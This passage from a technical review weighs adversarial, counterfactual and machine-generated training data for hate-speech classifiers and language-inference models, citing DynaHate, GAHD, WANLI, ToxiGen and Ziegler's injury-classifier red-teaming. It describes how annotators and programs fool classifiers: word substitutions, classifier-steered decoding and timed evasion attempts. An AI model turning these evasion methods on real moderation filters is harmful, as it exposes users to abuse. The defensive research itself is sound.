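For adversarial data, coverage means the range of targets, types of hate and phrasings in the entries. Vidgen and colleagues gave annotators a list of 29 groups to write about. Hate against black people and women appears most often, with more than 2,000 entries each, compared with 575 for disabled people and 410 for Arabs. Annotators did not record targets in round 1.

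The types of hate were even less balanced. The table covers rounds 2 to 4.

| Type of hate | Entries | Model error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Derogation (open insults and attacks) | 9,907 | 28.3% |
| Animosity (implicit or subtle hate) | 3,439 | 46.4% |
| Dehumanisation | 906 | 24.8% |
| Threats | 606 | 18.2% |
| Support for hateful people, groups or events | 207 | 55.4% |

The models misclassified support for hateful causes more often than any other type of hate, but it had the fewest examples. Annotators could choose which type to write, and an open insult is easier to write than convincing praise for an extremist movement. A project could set a quota for each type, as Vidgen and colleagues did for target groups in round 4 by assigning a group to each annotator.

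Coverage of phrasing is the hardest to check because nobody has a complete list of ways to express hate. The template ban and the search for real content were meant to widen the range of phrasing, but every sentence still came from one of 20 people. The entries are single texts rather than threads, so they contain little of what made conversations so difficult for the 2019 toxicity classifier.

### HatemojiBuild

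The four rounds of DynaHate made the model hard to fool only with the kinds of text its annotators had been writing, and emoji remained a large gap. In *Hatemoji*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) asked ten annotators to fool a model trained on all four rounds, using entries that contained at least one emoji. More than 60% of their first-round entries succeeded, a higher rate than at the very start of DynaHate.

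The gap narrowed quickly. After one week of writing and about 2,000 examples, F1 on the emoji test sets rose from 0.49 to 0.77, while F1 on DynaHate's tests fell only from 0.85 to 0.84. Two more weekly rounds brought no further gain. The finished dataset, HatemojiBuild, has 5,912 entries, half of them edited copies.

Kirk and colleagues also wrote HatemojiCheck, a suite of 3,930 short cases. After the first emoji round, accuracy rose from 78% to 88% on the whole suite and from 33% to 83% on hateful statements in which an emoji replaces the name of the group. But even after four rounds of DynaHate and one of emoji, the model got only 45% right on plain, harmless statements of the form "My new manager is [group]" and labelled the rest hateful.

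### GAHD

Relying on annotators' imagination makes collection slow and limits variety. Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, therefore used a different source of examples in each round. They produced GAHD, a German dataset of 10,996 entries, with these rounds:

1. Annotators wrote freely, and 41.3% of their entries fooled the model.
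2. The researchers translated DynaHate entries by machine and kept those that the model misclassified. Annotators checked the labels and could write new entries inspired by them.
3. The model classified a million sentences from German newspapers. It flagged 8,056 as hateful, nearly all of them presumably by mistake, and annotators checked 3,227 of these.
4. Annotators wrote contrast pairs for earlier entries that the model got wrong or was unsure about.

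In the third round, people read sentences from real publications instead of writing their own. They can find only harmless text that the model flags, because newspapers print so little hate speech.

Training on all four rounds raised macro F1 by 18 to 20 points on both GAHD's test set and the German version of HateCheck. Accuracy on the German HateCheck rose less, from 76.8% to 89.0%, because the gains were mostly on harmless cases, which are a minority of the suite but count for half of macro F1. The HateCheck result is again not fully independent, since the translated DynaHate entries include some that annotators wrote from the round 2 hints. Performance on ordinary German datasets fell slightly.

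Goldzycher and colleagues then added 800 training examples, drawn either from one round at a time or from all four together. The table shows the change in accuracy on HateCheck, in percentage points.

| Examples added | Hateful share of the source | Neutral statements about groups | Implicit insults | All of HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 written freely | 46% | +46.4 | −3.4 | +2.8 |
| 800 mostly translated | 74% | −31.4 | +23.4 | +1.2 |
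| 800 from newspapers | 1.5% | +45.0 | −31.0 | −2.1 |
| 800 mostly from contrast pairs | 39% | +57.9 | −30.3 | +1.3 |
| 800 from all four rounds | 42% | +55.0 | +3.4 | +9.8 |
| All 7,701 | 42% | +58.6 | +15.9 | +12.2 |

The mostly hateful translations made the model flag more text, hateful or not, and the newspaper sentences made it flag less. Overall accuracy changed little because the gains on one class nearly cancelled the losses on the other.

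The mixed sample of 800 produced four-fifths of the gain from the full training set. A better balance between hateful and harmless entries can explain only part of this, since the freely written examples had a similar balance but produced a much smaller gain. Variety in the examples' origins seems to matter more than their number, at least for a test suite that contains many kinds of sentence.

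## Adversarial data compared with ordinary data of the same size

The rise in DynaHate's scores from round to round may have causes other than adversarial examples. The later models trained on more data than the first, and the new entries came from trained annotators who all used one definition of hate. Ordinary entries by the same people might have raised the scores just as much. To find out, researchers need to collect both kinds side by side and train on equal numbers. Experiments of this kind have mostly found that adversarial data helps against further attacks. On text not written to fool a model, the results range from a clear gain to a loss.

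### A randomised trial with question writers

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned crowdworkers to three groups. One group wrote questions to fool the model BERT, one wrote questions to fool another model, ELECTRA, and one wrote questions without trying to fool a model. Each group wrote five questions for each of the same 10,000 passages, which were the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles.

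The researchers built three training sets, each with 11,330 questions about the same passages. The first set contained the questions that fooled BERT, out of five adversarial questions about each passage. For each passage, the second set contained the same number of questions drawn at random from those five, and the third contained the same number of random ordinary questions. The researchers then fine-tuned three models on each set, ten times each.

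The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one, averaged over three adversarial test sets from earlier research and over 12 other question-answering datasets.

| Fine-tuned model | Test sets | Only questions that fooled BERT | Random adversarial questions | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 3 adversarial | 16.9 | 19.5 | 17.7 |
| RoBERTa | 3 adversarial | 32.8 | 33.5 | 24.3 |
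| ELECTRA | 3 adversarial | 20.6 | 24.0 | 20.6 |
| BERT | 12 others | 23.4 | 30.2 | 33.2 |
| RoBERTa | 12 others | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| ELECTRA | 12 others | 29.5 | 34.5 | 35.9 |

All three models scored higher on the adversarial tests after training on random adversarial questions than after training on ordinary ones, but lower on average across the 12 other datasets. One of those 12, DROP, is itself adversarial, and RoBERTa scored 38.1% on it after training on the adversarial questions, compared with 24.4% after training on the ordinary ones. Without DROP, the average lead of ordinary questions for RoBERTa grows from 1.3 to 2.6 points.

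Training only on the questions that fooled BERT gave the worst results on the 12 datasets. Wrong recorded answers may be part of the reason. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, and roughly 27% of the questions in this group fooled BERT. If 5% of all the questions had a wrong recorded answer, and BERT's answers never matched those, nearly a fifth of the questions counted as fooling BERT would have wrong recorded answers.

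The successful questions also covered a narrower range. In validation sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 of the random adversarial ones and 50 of the successful ones. BERT was probably good at dates, so workers learned to stop asking about them. Annotators avoid common cases that the current model gets right, but a classifier still has to handle them.

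Developers usually add new examples to data they already have. RoBERTa averaged 46.6% on the 12 datasets after training on 23,100 existing questions. Adding the ordinary questions raised this to 47.7% and adding the random adversarial ones raised it to 47.0%, but adding only the successful ones lowered it to 42.2%. BERT gained from all three additions, in the same order. (ELECTRA's published scores for this arrangement largely repeat BERT's, which looks like a copying error.)

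### Twenty rounds on ten passages

A single round gives annotators no chance to attack a model that has learned from their earlier examples. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, therefore ran 20 rounds. To make this affordable, they used only ten passages. Crowdworkers wrote sentences that either followed from a passage or did not, under one of three conditions:

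- with no model to beat
- against a RoBERTa model that stayed the same throughout
- against a RoBERTa model that the researchers retrained after every round, about once a day

Workers wrote 11,000 sentences under each condition. At least three other people labelled each sentence, and the researchers discarded any sentence on which the labellers didn't strongly agree. This left 7,684 ordinary sentences and 6,911 adversarial ones written against the retrained model.

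For the main test, the researchers and five other specialists wrote 979 sentences about the same ten passages without a model. Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds, then its benefit levelled off. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the retrained-model condition reached 84.4% accuracy and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. This implies an accuracy of about 79% for ordinary data. Data collected against the unchanging model gave results between these two. All these differences were statistically significant.

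Each adversarial sentence cost about twice as much as an ordinary one. Wallace and colleagues argue that adversarial data was still better value in the long run, because accuracy with ordinary data was no longer rising much. For a small project, ordinary data would be the better choice, since it was cheaper and gave better results in the early rounds.

They also fine-tuned ALBERT, a model that no worker had attacked. It scored 83.1% when trained on the ordinary data and 85.8% when trained on the data from the retrained-model condition. This 2.7-point gain was about half as large as RoBERTa's, so part of RoBERTa's gain probably came from examples suited to its own weaknesses.

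All the models, including the one trained on none of the new sentences, did about equally well on two established test sets with other passages. The gain on new sentences about familiar passages did not extend to unfamiliar passages.

### Reconciling the two experiments

The two results conflict less than they appear to, because adversarial data showed no general advantage on independently collected datasets in either experiment. The large gain came on non-adversarial sentences about the passages used in training, a case that Kaushik and colleagues did not test in the same way.

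The trial also had only about three training questions per passage, while the 20-round experiment ended with almost 700. Even after four rounds, with roughly 140 questions per passage, ordinary data still gave better results. Adversarial data may become useful only once ordinary examples have covered the common cases. Moderation datasets rarely cover any one subject so thoroughly, so it is hard to say how much data moderation would need before adversarial examples did better than ordinary ones.

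More rounds probably helped too, because workers could not keep exploiting the same weakness once the model was retrained. But data collected against a model that was never retrained also beat ordinary data, so retraining cannot fully explain the advantage. More thorough label checks may have contributed, since adversarial collection tends to concentrate wrong labels among the examples that appear to fool the model.

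Wallace and colleagues attribute the gain partly to greater diversity and fewer shortcuts, but their measurements give limited support to this. With equal numbers of sentences, the data from the retrained-model condition contained 10% more distinct word pairs than the ordinary data, but its sentences were also 20% longer. A model that saw the sentence without the passage guessed the label correctly 75.4% of the time on the ordinary data and 69.7% on the adversarial data. Always choosing the more common label would have scored 58.5% and 54.6% respectively, so most of the difference in the model's accuracy may come from label balance.

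### Contrast pairs for sexism and hate speech

Researchers have made similar comparisons for contrast pairs, using classifiers closer to those used in moderation. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, replaced part of the original training data with edited copies and kept the total the same. Half of the hate speech examples were edited copies, all from DynaHate. In the sexism data, a quarter were edited copies, all of them sexist posts that people had made harmless.

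When BERT was trained with contrast pairs, its macro F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.66 on an independent sexism dataset and from 0.63 to 0.66 for hate speech on independent tweets about immigrants and women. On test data from the original sources, its macro F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.81 for sexism and from 0.98 to 0.93 for hate speech.

The 0.98 is surprisingly high for DynaHate, whose own target models scored below 0.80 on the later rounds. Leaving out edited copies probably made the test easier, but some training and test texts may also overlap. The independent tests are better evidence. They compare adding contrast pairs with adding more original DynaHate entries, many of which people wrote to fool a model, so they do not show how contrast pairs compare with ordinary platform posts.

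Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, repeated the comparison with RoBERTa, again with equal training sizes. They used three independent datasets for sexism and four for hate speech, as well as HateCheck. Human-written pairs improved results on nearly all of these. (They also tested machine-written edits, which did less well on hate speech.)

Contrast pairs do not help on every task. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found that for natural language inference, the pairs worked no better than a similar amount of ordinary data, and sometimes worse.

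### More false positives on identity words

A classifier can also reach a higher macro F1 while doing worse for the people it is meant to protect. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022) tested BERT on independent posts that contain gendered or identity words, and on HateCheck. The arrows in the table show the change from training without contrast pairs to training with them.

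| Classifier and test | False positive rate | False negative rate | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, posts with gendered words | 16% → 37% | 64% → 33% | 0.57 → 0.65 |
| Sexism, HateCheck cases about women | 32% → 49% | 57% → 41% | 0.49 → 0.53 |
| Hate speech, posts with identity words | 36% → 43% | 44% → 24% | 0.60 → 0.65 |
| Hate speech, all of HateCheck | 24% → 8% | 35% → 13% | 0.67 → 0.88 |

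In three of the four tests, the classifier caught more abuse but also flagged more harmless text. Balanced accuracy on the posts with gendered words rose from 60% to 65%, so the classifier became somewhat better at telling sexist posts from non-sexist ones. But much of the drop in missed sexism came from flagging more posts of both kinds.

Slightly more than half of the posts in that test were sexist. Suppose a site has 1,000 posts with gendered words, of which only 50 are sexist. At the error rates in the table, contrast pairs would reduce the number of missed sexist posts from 32 to about 17, but increase the number of wrongly flagged posts from 152 to about 352. The site could raise the threshold to avoid some of the wrong flags, but would lose some of the gain in recall.

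The kind of edit helps explain the extra false positives. About 79% of the sexism edits changed a gendered word, as when an annotator changed "Females should not commentate on sport" to "AI should not commentate on sport". As with DynaHate's swaps to "the local council", the word remains only in the abusive original. For hate speech, only 23% of the edits changed an identity word, while 55% changed words that express feeling. Training on edits to feeling words may explain why the classifier learned to accept statements such as "I absolutely adore Muslims".

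The improvement on HateCheck may again be partly due to the hints given to DynaHate's annotators, and false positives for hate speech rose on independent posts. Sen and colleagues recommend mixing types of edit, which produced fewer false positives than editing only identity words. A team writing contrast pairs should therefore keep the identity word in many of the harmless versions and measure errors on harmless posts separately.

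### How long people need to find a failure

Test accuracy becomes uninformative when a classifier makes very few errors. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) had this problem in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* with a classifier for a story-writing program. The classifier had to block any new sentence that introduced a physical injury to a character.

The researchers fine-tuned DeBERTaV3-large on 166,210 labelled story excerpts, then collected adversarial examples in three stages. People first wrote 1,492 examples by hand. A language model then produced 12,514 paraphrases of successful attacks. In the third stage, people made 4,904 rewrites using a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's injury score. At each stage, the researchers replaced ordinary examples with an equal number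 of adversarial ones, so the training set stayed the same size and was about 11% adversarial by the end.

The table compares the first and last classifiers. The times are averages for contractors trying to find an injury that the classifier would let through.

| Measure | Ordinary data only | With all adversarial data |
|---|---|---|
| Missed injuries in 2,447 injurious excerpts | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless excerpts wrongly blocked | 25.5% | 24.5% |
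| Time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The ordinary test was unlikely to detect an improvement. If adversarial training had halved the true rate of missed injuries, the expected number of misses would have fallen from two to one, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The researchers had already labelled about 100,000 new excerpts to find the 2,447 injurious ones. They would have needed to label about 2.5 million to get 50 misses from the first classifier, enough for a useful comparison.

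The time to find a failure measures how hard it is to defeat the classifier on purpose. Test accuracy measures how often the classifier is right on texts drawn at random, but an attacker can keep rewording a text until it gets through. If each attempt takes *t* minutes and succeeds with probability *q*, the average time to a success is *t*/*q*. With two-minute attempts, an average of 20 minutes means one attempt in 10 succeeds, and 44 minutes means one in 22. Two classifiers with the same low error rate on ordinary posts can differ this much in how long it takes to evade them.

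The result also depends on who is attacking. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Daniel Ziegler (posting as dmz, 2022) later judged the project more harshly than the paper had. Most of the contractors' successes were borderline, such as a vague reference to an injury the day before. A colleague using the same tool took about 40 minutes to find a blatant failure, a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The final classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of being injurious.

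Ziegler also suspects that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise signs of the attacks themselves. Many contractors reused simple tactics, and the researchers updated the target model only once while collecting the final set of rewrites. A test with new attackers who use different tactics would show how much of the gain remains.

The classifiers missed so few injuries because the researchers set a very strict threshold, which blocked about a quarter of harmless excerpts. This is a further obstacle for moderation, because few sites could remove a quarter of their users' harmless comments, whereas a story generator can produce another sentence.

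### Designing a decisive comparison

An adversarial dataset can cost more than an ordinary one of the same size. An Adversarial NLI example cost about twice as much as an SNLI one, so the same budget buys about half as many. Keeping only the examples that fool the model raises the cost per example further. In the trial by Kaushik and colleagues, pay came to roughly 70 cents for each question that fooled BERT, including failed attempts, compared with 15 cents for an ordinary question.

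A decisive test for moderation would therefore give each method the same budget, including the cost of label checks, and assign annotators to the methods at random. One group would write adversarial posts, another would write ordinary ones, and a third would label posts sampled from a platform, as a moderation team normally would. The researchers would need to train classifiers at several levels of spending, because adversarial data may give worse results than ordinary data at first and better results later.

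Researchers who compare adversarial with ordinary data should also report how they chose the adversarial examples. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) gives evidence that this choice affects robustness in models that generate text. With 16 adversarial prompts for each harmful behaviour, robustness was 78% when the prompts were likely to produce that behaviour in an undefended model and 39% when they were unlikely to. The experiment did not include an equal number of ordinary examples, so it does not show whether adversarial ones are better.

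Annotators should attack several kinds of model, and the final comparison should include at least one model that nobody attacked. Otherwise, the result may depend on the weaknesses of a single model. Researchers should train each final classifier several times with different seeds.

The test posts should come from platforms and periods that contributed nothing to the training data, with a separate set of harmless posts that mention protected groups. If every classifier's threshold were set to give the same false positive rate on a separate sample of ordinary posts, a classifier would not appear better at detection just because it flags more posts. Annotators who wrote none of the training data could then try to fool each classifier and record how long it takes.

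## Generating hard examples by machine

Language models can write new training examples much faster than people, and a data map can supply examples for them to imitate. This approach has worked well on a general language task where people labelled everything the model wrote. The evidence for toxicity classifiers is weaker, partly because some researchers assumed that the generated text had the label they asked for.

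### WANLI

Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, combined a data map with a language model to build a dataset of 107,885 sentence pairs. They started with MultiNLI, mapped it with RoBERTa-large and then worked in four stages:

1. Take a seed pair from the 25% of MultiNLI with the highest variability. Find the four pairs with the same label that RoBERTa-large represents most similarly.
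2. Give all five pairs to GPT-3 and have it write five new ones on the same pattern.
3. Discard copies and obvious failures, then keep the half of the generated pairs that are probably most ambiguous for RoBERTa-large.
4. Show each remaining pair to two crowdworkers, who label it and may revise or discard it.

The pairs in a group tend to involve the same kind of reasoning. For example, one seed pair goes from a 5% chance that a part has no defect to a 95% chance that it has one. GPT-3's new pair goes from 1% of seats being vacant to 99% being occupied.

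The filter in stage 3 cannot use ordinary variability, because a new pair has no recorded label and the model has never trained on it. Liu and colleagues therefore ran each new pair through copies of the model saved after each epoch:

estimated max variability = the largest value, over all labels y, of σ(p₁(y), p₂(y), …, p_E(y))

Here p₁(y) is the probability that the copy from epoch 1 assigns to label y, and so on. With only two labels, the probabilities add up to 1, so both labels have the same standard deviation. If three saved copies give a comment probabilities of 0.30, 0.75 and 0.45 of being hateful, the standard deviation is 0.19 whichever label is correct. A moderation team could therefore use the same calculation to find ambiguous cases among real, unlabelled posts.

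The crowdworkers' labels were essential. Liu and colleagues kept equal numbers of pairs for each intended label, but only 15% of the pairs in the finished dataset are contradictions, so the crowdworkers must have relabelled or discarded more than half of the pairs intended as contradictions.

The table shows the accuracy of RoBERTa-large after training on different datasets. The test sets include HANS, which checks whether a model relies on overlapping words, and several sets converted from question-answering and fact-checking data.

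| Test set | MultiNLI (393,000 pairs) | MultiNLI + Adversarial NLI (556,000) | MultiNLI + WANLI (496,000) | WANLI alone (103,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI Diagnostics | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.6 | 72.7 |
| HANS | 78.1 | 77.9 | 82.0 | 89.3 |
| QNLI | 52.7 | 62.4 | 68.4 | 81.4 |
| Winograd NLI | 56.1 | 57.1 | 60.1 | 67.3 |
| Natural Questions NLI | 62.3 | 62.8 | 63.2 | 64.2 |
| Adversarial NLI | 32.4 | 53.8 (in-distribution) | 36.8 | 41.1 |
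| FEVER-NLI | 68.3 | 72.3 | 70.8 | 70.1 |
| BIG-Bench NLI | 64.7 | 71.1 | 70.8 | 85.2 |

A classifier trained on WANLI alone beat one trained on MultiNLI on all eight test sets, with about a quarter of the data. Adding MultiNLI to WANLI lowered accuracy on seven of them. A classifier trained only on Adversarial NLI, whose examples people wrote to fool a model, scored 80.6% on HANS and 77.1% on BIG-Bench NLI, about eight points below the WANLI classifier on each.

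These results do not show how much the data map contributed, because Liu and colleagues could not afford to build a second dataset from randomly chosen seeds for comparison. The gain might come mainly from GPT-3's more varied sentences or from the fresh human labels.

### Mixing examples inside the network

A cheaper method creates new training examples without writing any text. A network turns each text into a list of numbers, and one can average the lists for two texts. Park and Caragea (2022), in *A Data Cartography based MixUp for Pre-trained Language Models*, pair an easy-to-learn example *i* with an ambiguous example *j* and combine both their representations *x* and their labels *y*:

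x_new = λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j

y_new = λy_i + (1 − λ)y_j

The program draws λ at random between 0 and 1 for each mix. With λ at 0.7, mixing the easy good-luck comment ("not hateful") with the ambiguous comment about "them" ("hateful") gives a label of 0.7 for "not hateful" and 0.3 for "hateful". Nobody can read the mixed example to check whether the label makes sense.

Park and Caragea took a third of the data from each region. They then used the area under the margin to remove easy examples that looked mislabelled, leaving 20% to 25% of the data in the easy set. They trained BERT on the remaining examples and the mixes. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last three rows are the out-of-distribution sets.

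| Test set | All data, no mixing | Random pairs from both regions | Easy with ambiguous, no filter | Easy with ambiguous, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 90.0 | 89.6 | 89.7 | 90.3 |
| Quora question pairs | 90.3 | 89.9 | 89.8 | 90.4 |
| SWAG | 79.4 | 79.2 | 78.4 | 79.6 |
| MultiNLI | 73.5 | 73.2 | 72.8 | 74.3 |
| Twitter paraphrases | 87.6 | 87.2 | 87.6 | 87.9 |
| HellaSwag | 34.5 | 34.4 | 34.1 | 35.2 |

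The full method gave the best result in every row, but its lead over ordinary training was less than one point. Park and Caragea attribute the method's lead over random mixing to the choice of pairs, but their figures suggest that the filter explains it. Without the filter, pairing easy with ambiguous examples beat random pairing in only two of six comparisons.

The method also reduced expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, from 7.1% to 2.9% on MultiNLI. More reliable probabilities could matter to a site that uses scores to decide which comments to send to moderators. *Improving Spoken Language Identification with Map-Mix* (2023) applies the same pairing to speech recordings and drops the hard-to-learn ones.

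### ToxiGen and a classifier in the loop

Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) built *ToxiGen*, the dataset on which Perspective missed three-quarters of the hateful statements, from human-written sentences. They collected 20 to 50 harmless sentences about each of 13 groups, and built similar sets of toxic sentences without slurs. They then prompted GPT-3 to imitate samples from these sets, which produced 274,186 statements, and gave each statement the same label, harmless or toxic, as the sentences in its prompt.

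For 14,174 of the statements, the researchers used a procedure called ALICE, in which a toxicity classifier, HateBERT, influences the choice of each next word:

score = ½ ln p(word, according to GPT-3) + ½ ln p(wrong label, according to HateBERT)

The wrong label is "harmless" after a toxic prompt and "toxic" after a harmless one. Suppose GPT-3 gives one word a probability of 0.20 and another 0.10, and HateBERT gives the wrong label a probability of 0.30 for the text with the first word and 0.90 for the text with the second. With equal weights, the words are ranked by the product of their two probabilities, which is 0.06 for the first and 0.09 for the second, so the second word ranks higher.

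The researchers compared statements generated with and without ALICE on 125 prompts. HateBERT misclassified 26.4% of the statements generated with ALICE and 16.8% of the others. But steering a toxic statement towards a "harmless" score often made it harmless. Annotators judged only 40.3% of the statements generated from toxic prompts with ALICE to be toxic, compared with 67.7% without it. Across both kinds of prompt, the assigned label disagreed with the annotators' judgement for about 34% of the statements generated with ALICE and 18% of the others.

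Hartvigsen and colleagues still used the prompt labels to fine-tune two existing toxicity classifiers. The table gives AUC, for which random guessing scores 0.50.

| Classifier and test set | Before | ALICE statements | Equal number without ALICE | Both sets together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT, Social Bias Frames | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| HateBERT, Implicit Hate Corpus | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
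| HateBERT, DynaHate | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| HateBERT, ToxiGen | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| RoBERTa, Social Bias Frames | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| RoBERTa, Implicit Hate Corpus | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| RoBERTa, DynaHate | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

Training on generated statements improved results on all three human-written datasets, but ALICE had no consistent advantage over ordinary generation. Combining statements from both methods worked best, perhaps because it doubled the training data. Hartvigsen and colleagues did not compare the generated statements with an equal number of human-written ones, so a team could not tell from these results which kind to buy.

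### Machine-written contrast pairs

Contrast pairs depend on correct labels even more, because an edit that fails to reverse the label teaches the model the opposite of what it should learn. In a 2023 study, Sen and colleagues compared human edits with edits by ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5), the smaller language model Flan-T5, and Polyjuice, which makes several kinds of general edit. For training, the researchers assumed that every machine edit had reversed the label.

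Two of the researchers then checked 100 edits from each program for each task. ChatGPT failed to reverse the label in 14% of the sexism edits and 42% of the hate speech edits. The other two programs together failed in about 79% of the sexism edits and 84% of the hate speech edits, calculated from the totals. Flan-T5, for instance, changed a claim that men are more willing than women to take risks into a claim that men are less willing, which is still a sexist generalisation.

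As in their 2021 study, edits made up a quarter of the sexism training data and half of the hate speech data. ChatGPT's failed edits therefore left about 3.5% of the sexism labels and 21% of the hate speech labels wrong. This helps explain why models trained on its edits did noticeably worse on independent hate speech datasets than models trained on human edits. For sexism, a mixture of human and machine edits gave the best results.

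ChatGPT also changed more of each text than people did, with an average of 14.5 words or word parts per hate speech example compared with 6.7. In one case, it turned a complaint about female engineering teachers into a statement that the writer had no preference between women and men. When an edit changes this much, the classifier can learn from differences unrelated to the label.

Sen and colleagues calculated pointwise usable information for the edits and found that ChatGPT's hate speech edits were easier to classify than the human ones. They suggest that the human edits were ambiguous enough to improve performance on unfamiliar text. Wrong labels could also explain the difference in performance, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

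### Training on attacked text

The simplest generated examples are existing comments in which a program has changed a few words to fool the classifier. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, attacked BERT and RoBERTa classifiers this way. Their program used the classifier's weights to find word substitutions that would mislead it, such as replacing "observations" with "terms" in an insult. They then retrained each classifier on three ordinary texts for every attacked one.

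They did this with ToxiGen and with human-written comments released by Jigsaw. The table shows percent accuracy before and after retraining.

| Classifier and data | Ordinary text | Attacked text |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.3 → 82.9 | 0.2 → 45.3 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.2 → 86.5 | 0.0 → 58.9 |
| BERT, Jigsaw comments | 94.9 → 88.7 | 0.0 → 65.8 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw comments | 94.5 → 83.6 | 0.0 → 59.1 |

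Retraining raised accuracy on attacked ToxiGen text by 45 and 59 points without reducing accuracy on ordinary text, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary Jigsaw comments by 6 and 11 points. Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute the difference to the classifiers' internal structure. They switched off each attention head, a component that combines information from different words, and measured the effect. The Jigsaw classifiers relied heavily on one head, while the ToxiGen classifiers relied on many. They argue that retraining disrupts the single important head in the Jigsaw classifiers.

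A simpler possible explanation is that the test sets contain different shares of toxic text. About half of the ToxiGen statements are toxic, but only 583 of the 7,400 Jigsaw comments (7.9%) are. If retraining raised both recall and the false positive rate by ten points, accuracy would stay about the same on ToxiGen but fall by 8.4 points on the Jigsaw comments, which is close to the reported losses.

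The Jigsaw results fit this account. At 83.6% accuracy, the retrained RoBERTa made about 1,217 errors on the 7,400 comments. Only 583 comments were toxic, so at least 634 of the errors were harmless comments that it flagged. Before retraining, it had made about 411 errors in total. A program that flagged nothing would have scored 92.1%, better than either retrained classifier. Balanced accuracy before and after retraining would show whether the classifiers became worse at telling toxic comments from harmless ones or just flagged more comments.

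The gains on attacked text are also less impressive than they look. The attacked texts had already fooled the original classifier, so its accuracy on them is close to zero. Guessing at random would score about 50%, and the retrained ToxiGen classifiers scored 45.3% and 58.9%. Furniturewala and Zubiaga also do not say whether the test excluded the attacked texts used for training. Someone who attacked the retrained classifiers directly might well fool them again.

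For the Jigsaw classifiers, they recommend switching off the two most exploited heads instead, which lowered RoBERTa's ordinary accuracy by only 0.6 points. The drop was this small because few of the comments were toxic. In their other tests, accuracy fell by 1.7 points when 10% of comments were toxic and by 36.9 points when 90% were. These two figures imply that recall on toxic comments fell by about 41 points. The same calculation for attacked comments shows that switching off the heads corrected about 97% of the errors on harmless comments and almost none of those on toxic ones, so it mostly made the classifier flag fewer comments.

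### Evidence from images

Work on images suggests that the hardest original examples may be poor material for this kind of training. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks on 50,000 small photographs, altering the pixels at each step to make the network misclassify them. They ranked the photographs by how often a model got them wrong during training, which is the reverse of ranking by correctness.

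Leaving the 10,000 hardest photographs out of training raised accuracy on attacked images from 51.8% to 53.4%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 87.2% to 84.7%. Leaving out the 10,000 easiest lowered accuracy on attacked images to 49.7%. Lee and colleagues found that the network could classify the hardest photographs only by memorising them. It classified attacked versions correctly after training on the photographs, but got almost none right if the photographs had been left out.

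Text classifiers may behave differently from image classifiers, because attacks on text replace whole characters or words instead of shifting pixel values slightly. A team could test this by generating attacks separately from easy, ambiguous and hard-to-learn comments and training on equal numbers of each.

### Rewording posts before classifying them

Language models can also help when a post arrives. In *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) have a language model reword each post several times without changing its meaning. A classifier scores the original and the rewordings, and the system averages the scores. If a disguised threat scores 0.2 and three rewordings score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, the average is 0.65.

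The method relies on the classifier recognising the threat in plain wording. It should therefore help more with altered spellings and odd synonyms than with implicit hate, which a classifier may miss however the sentence is worded. Running a language model on every post also adds cost and delay.

Chai and colleagues report better accuracy under attack on datasets of hate speech, rumours and extremist content. Their full system also combines several classifiers, learns how much weight to give each prediction and trains on simulated attacks, so the result does not show how much the rewording contributed.

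### Checking generated examples

Wrong labels are the easiest risk to measure. People can label a random sample of the generated texts without seeing the intended labels, with a separate sample for each label and each type of edit. A sample of 100 gives a rough estimate. If 42 of its labels are wrong, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 52%. WANLI, ToxiGen and the machine-written contrast pairs all came from models now several generations old. Newer models probably follow instructions better, but a team would need to repeat the check for its own model and policy. If the error rate is high, people need to label every text, as they did for WANLI.

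Artificial style is harder to notice. For 90.5% of the machine-written statements in a ToxiGen sample, most annotators thought a human had written them. Yet the fine-tuned HateBERT scored 0.96 on ToxiGen and at most 0.71 on the human-written datasets, and part of that gap may come from the classifier learning patterns in GPT-3's writing. WANLI has a related problem, since a model that saw only the first sentence of each pair predicted 42.9% of the labels correctly, compared with 33% by chance. In MultiNLI, the first sentence alone can't predict the label because each one appears with all three labels.

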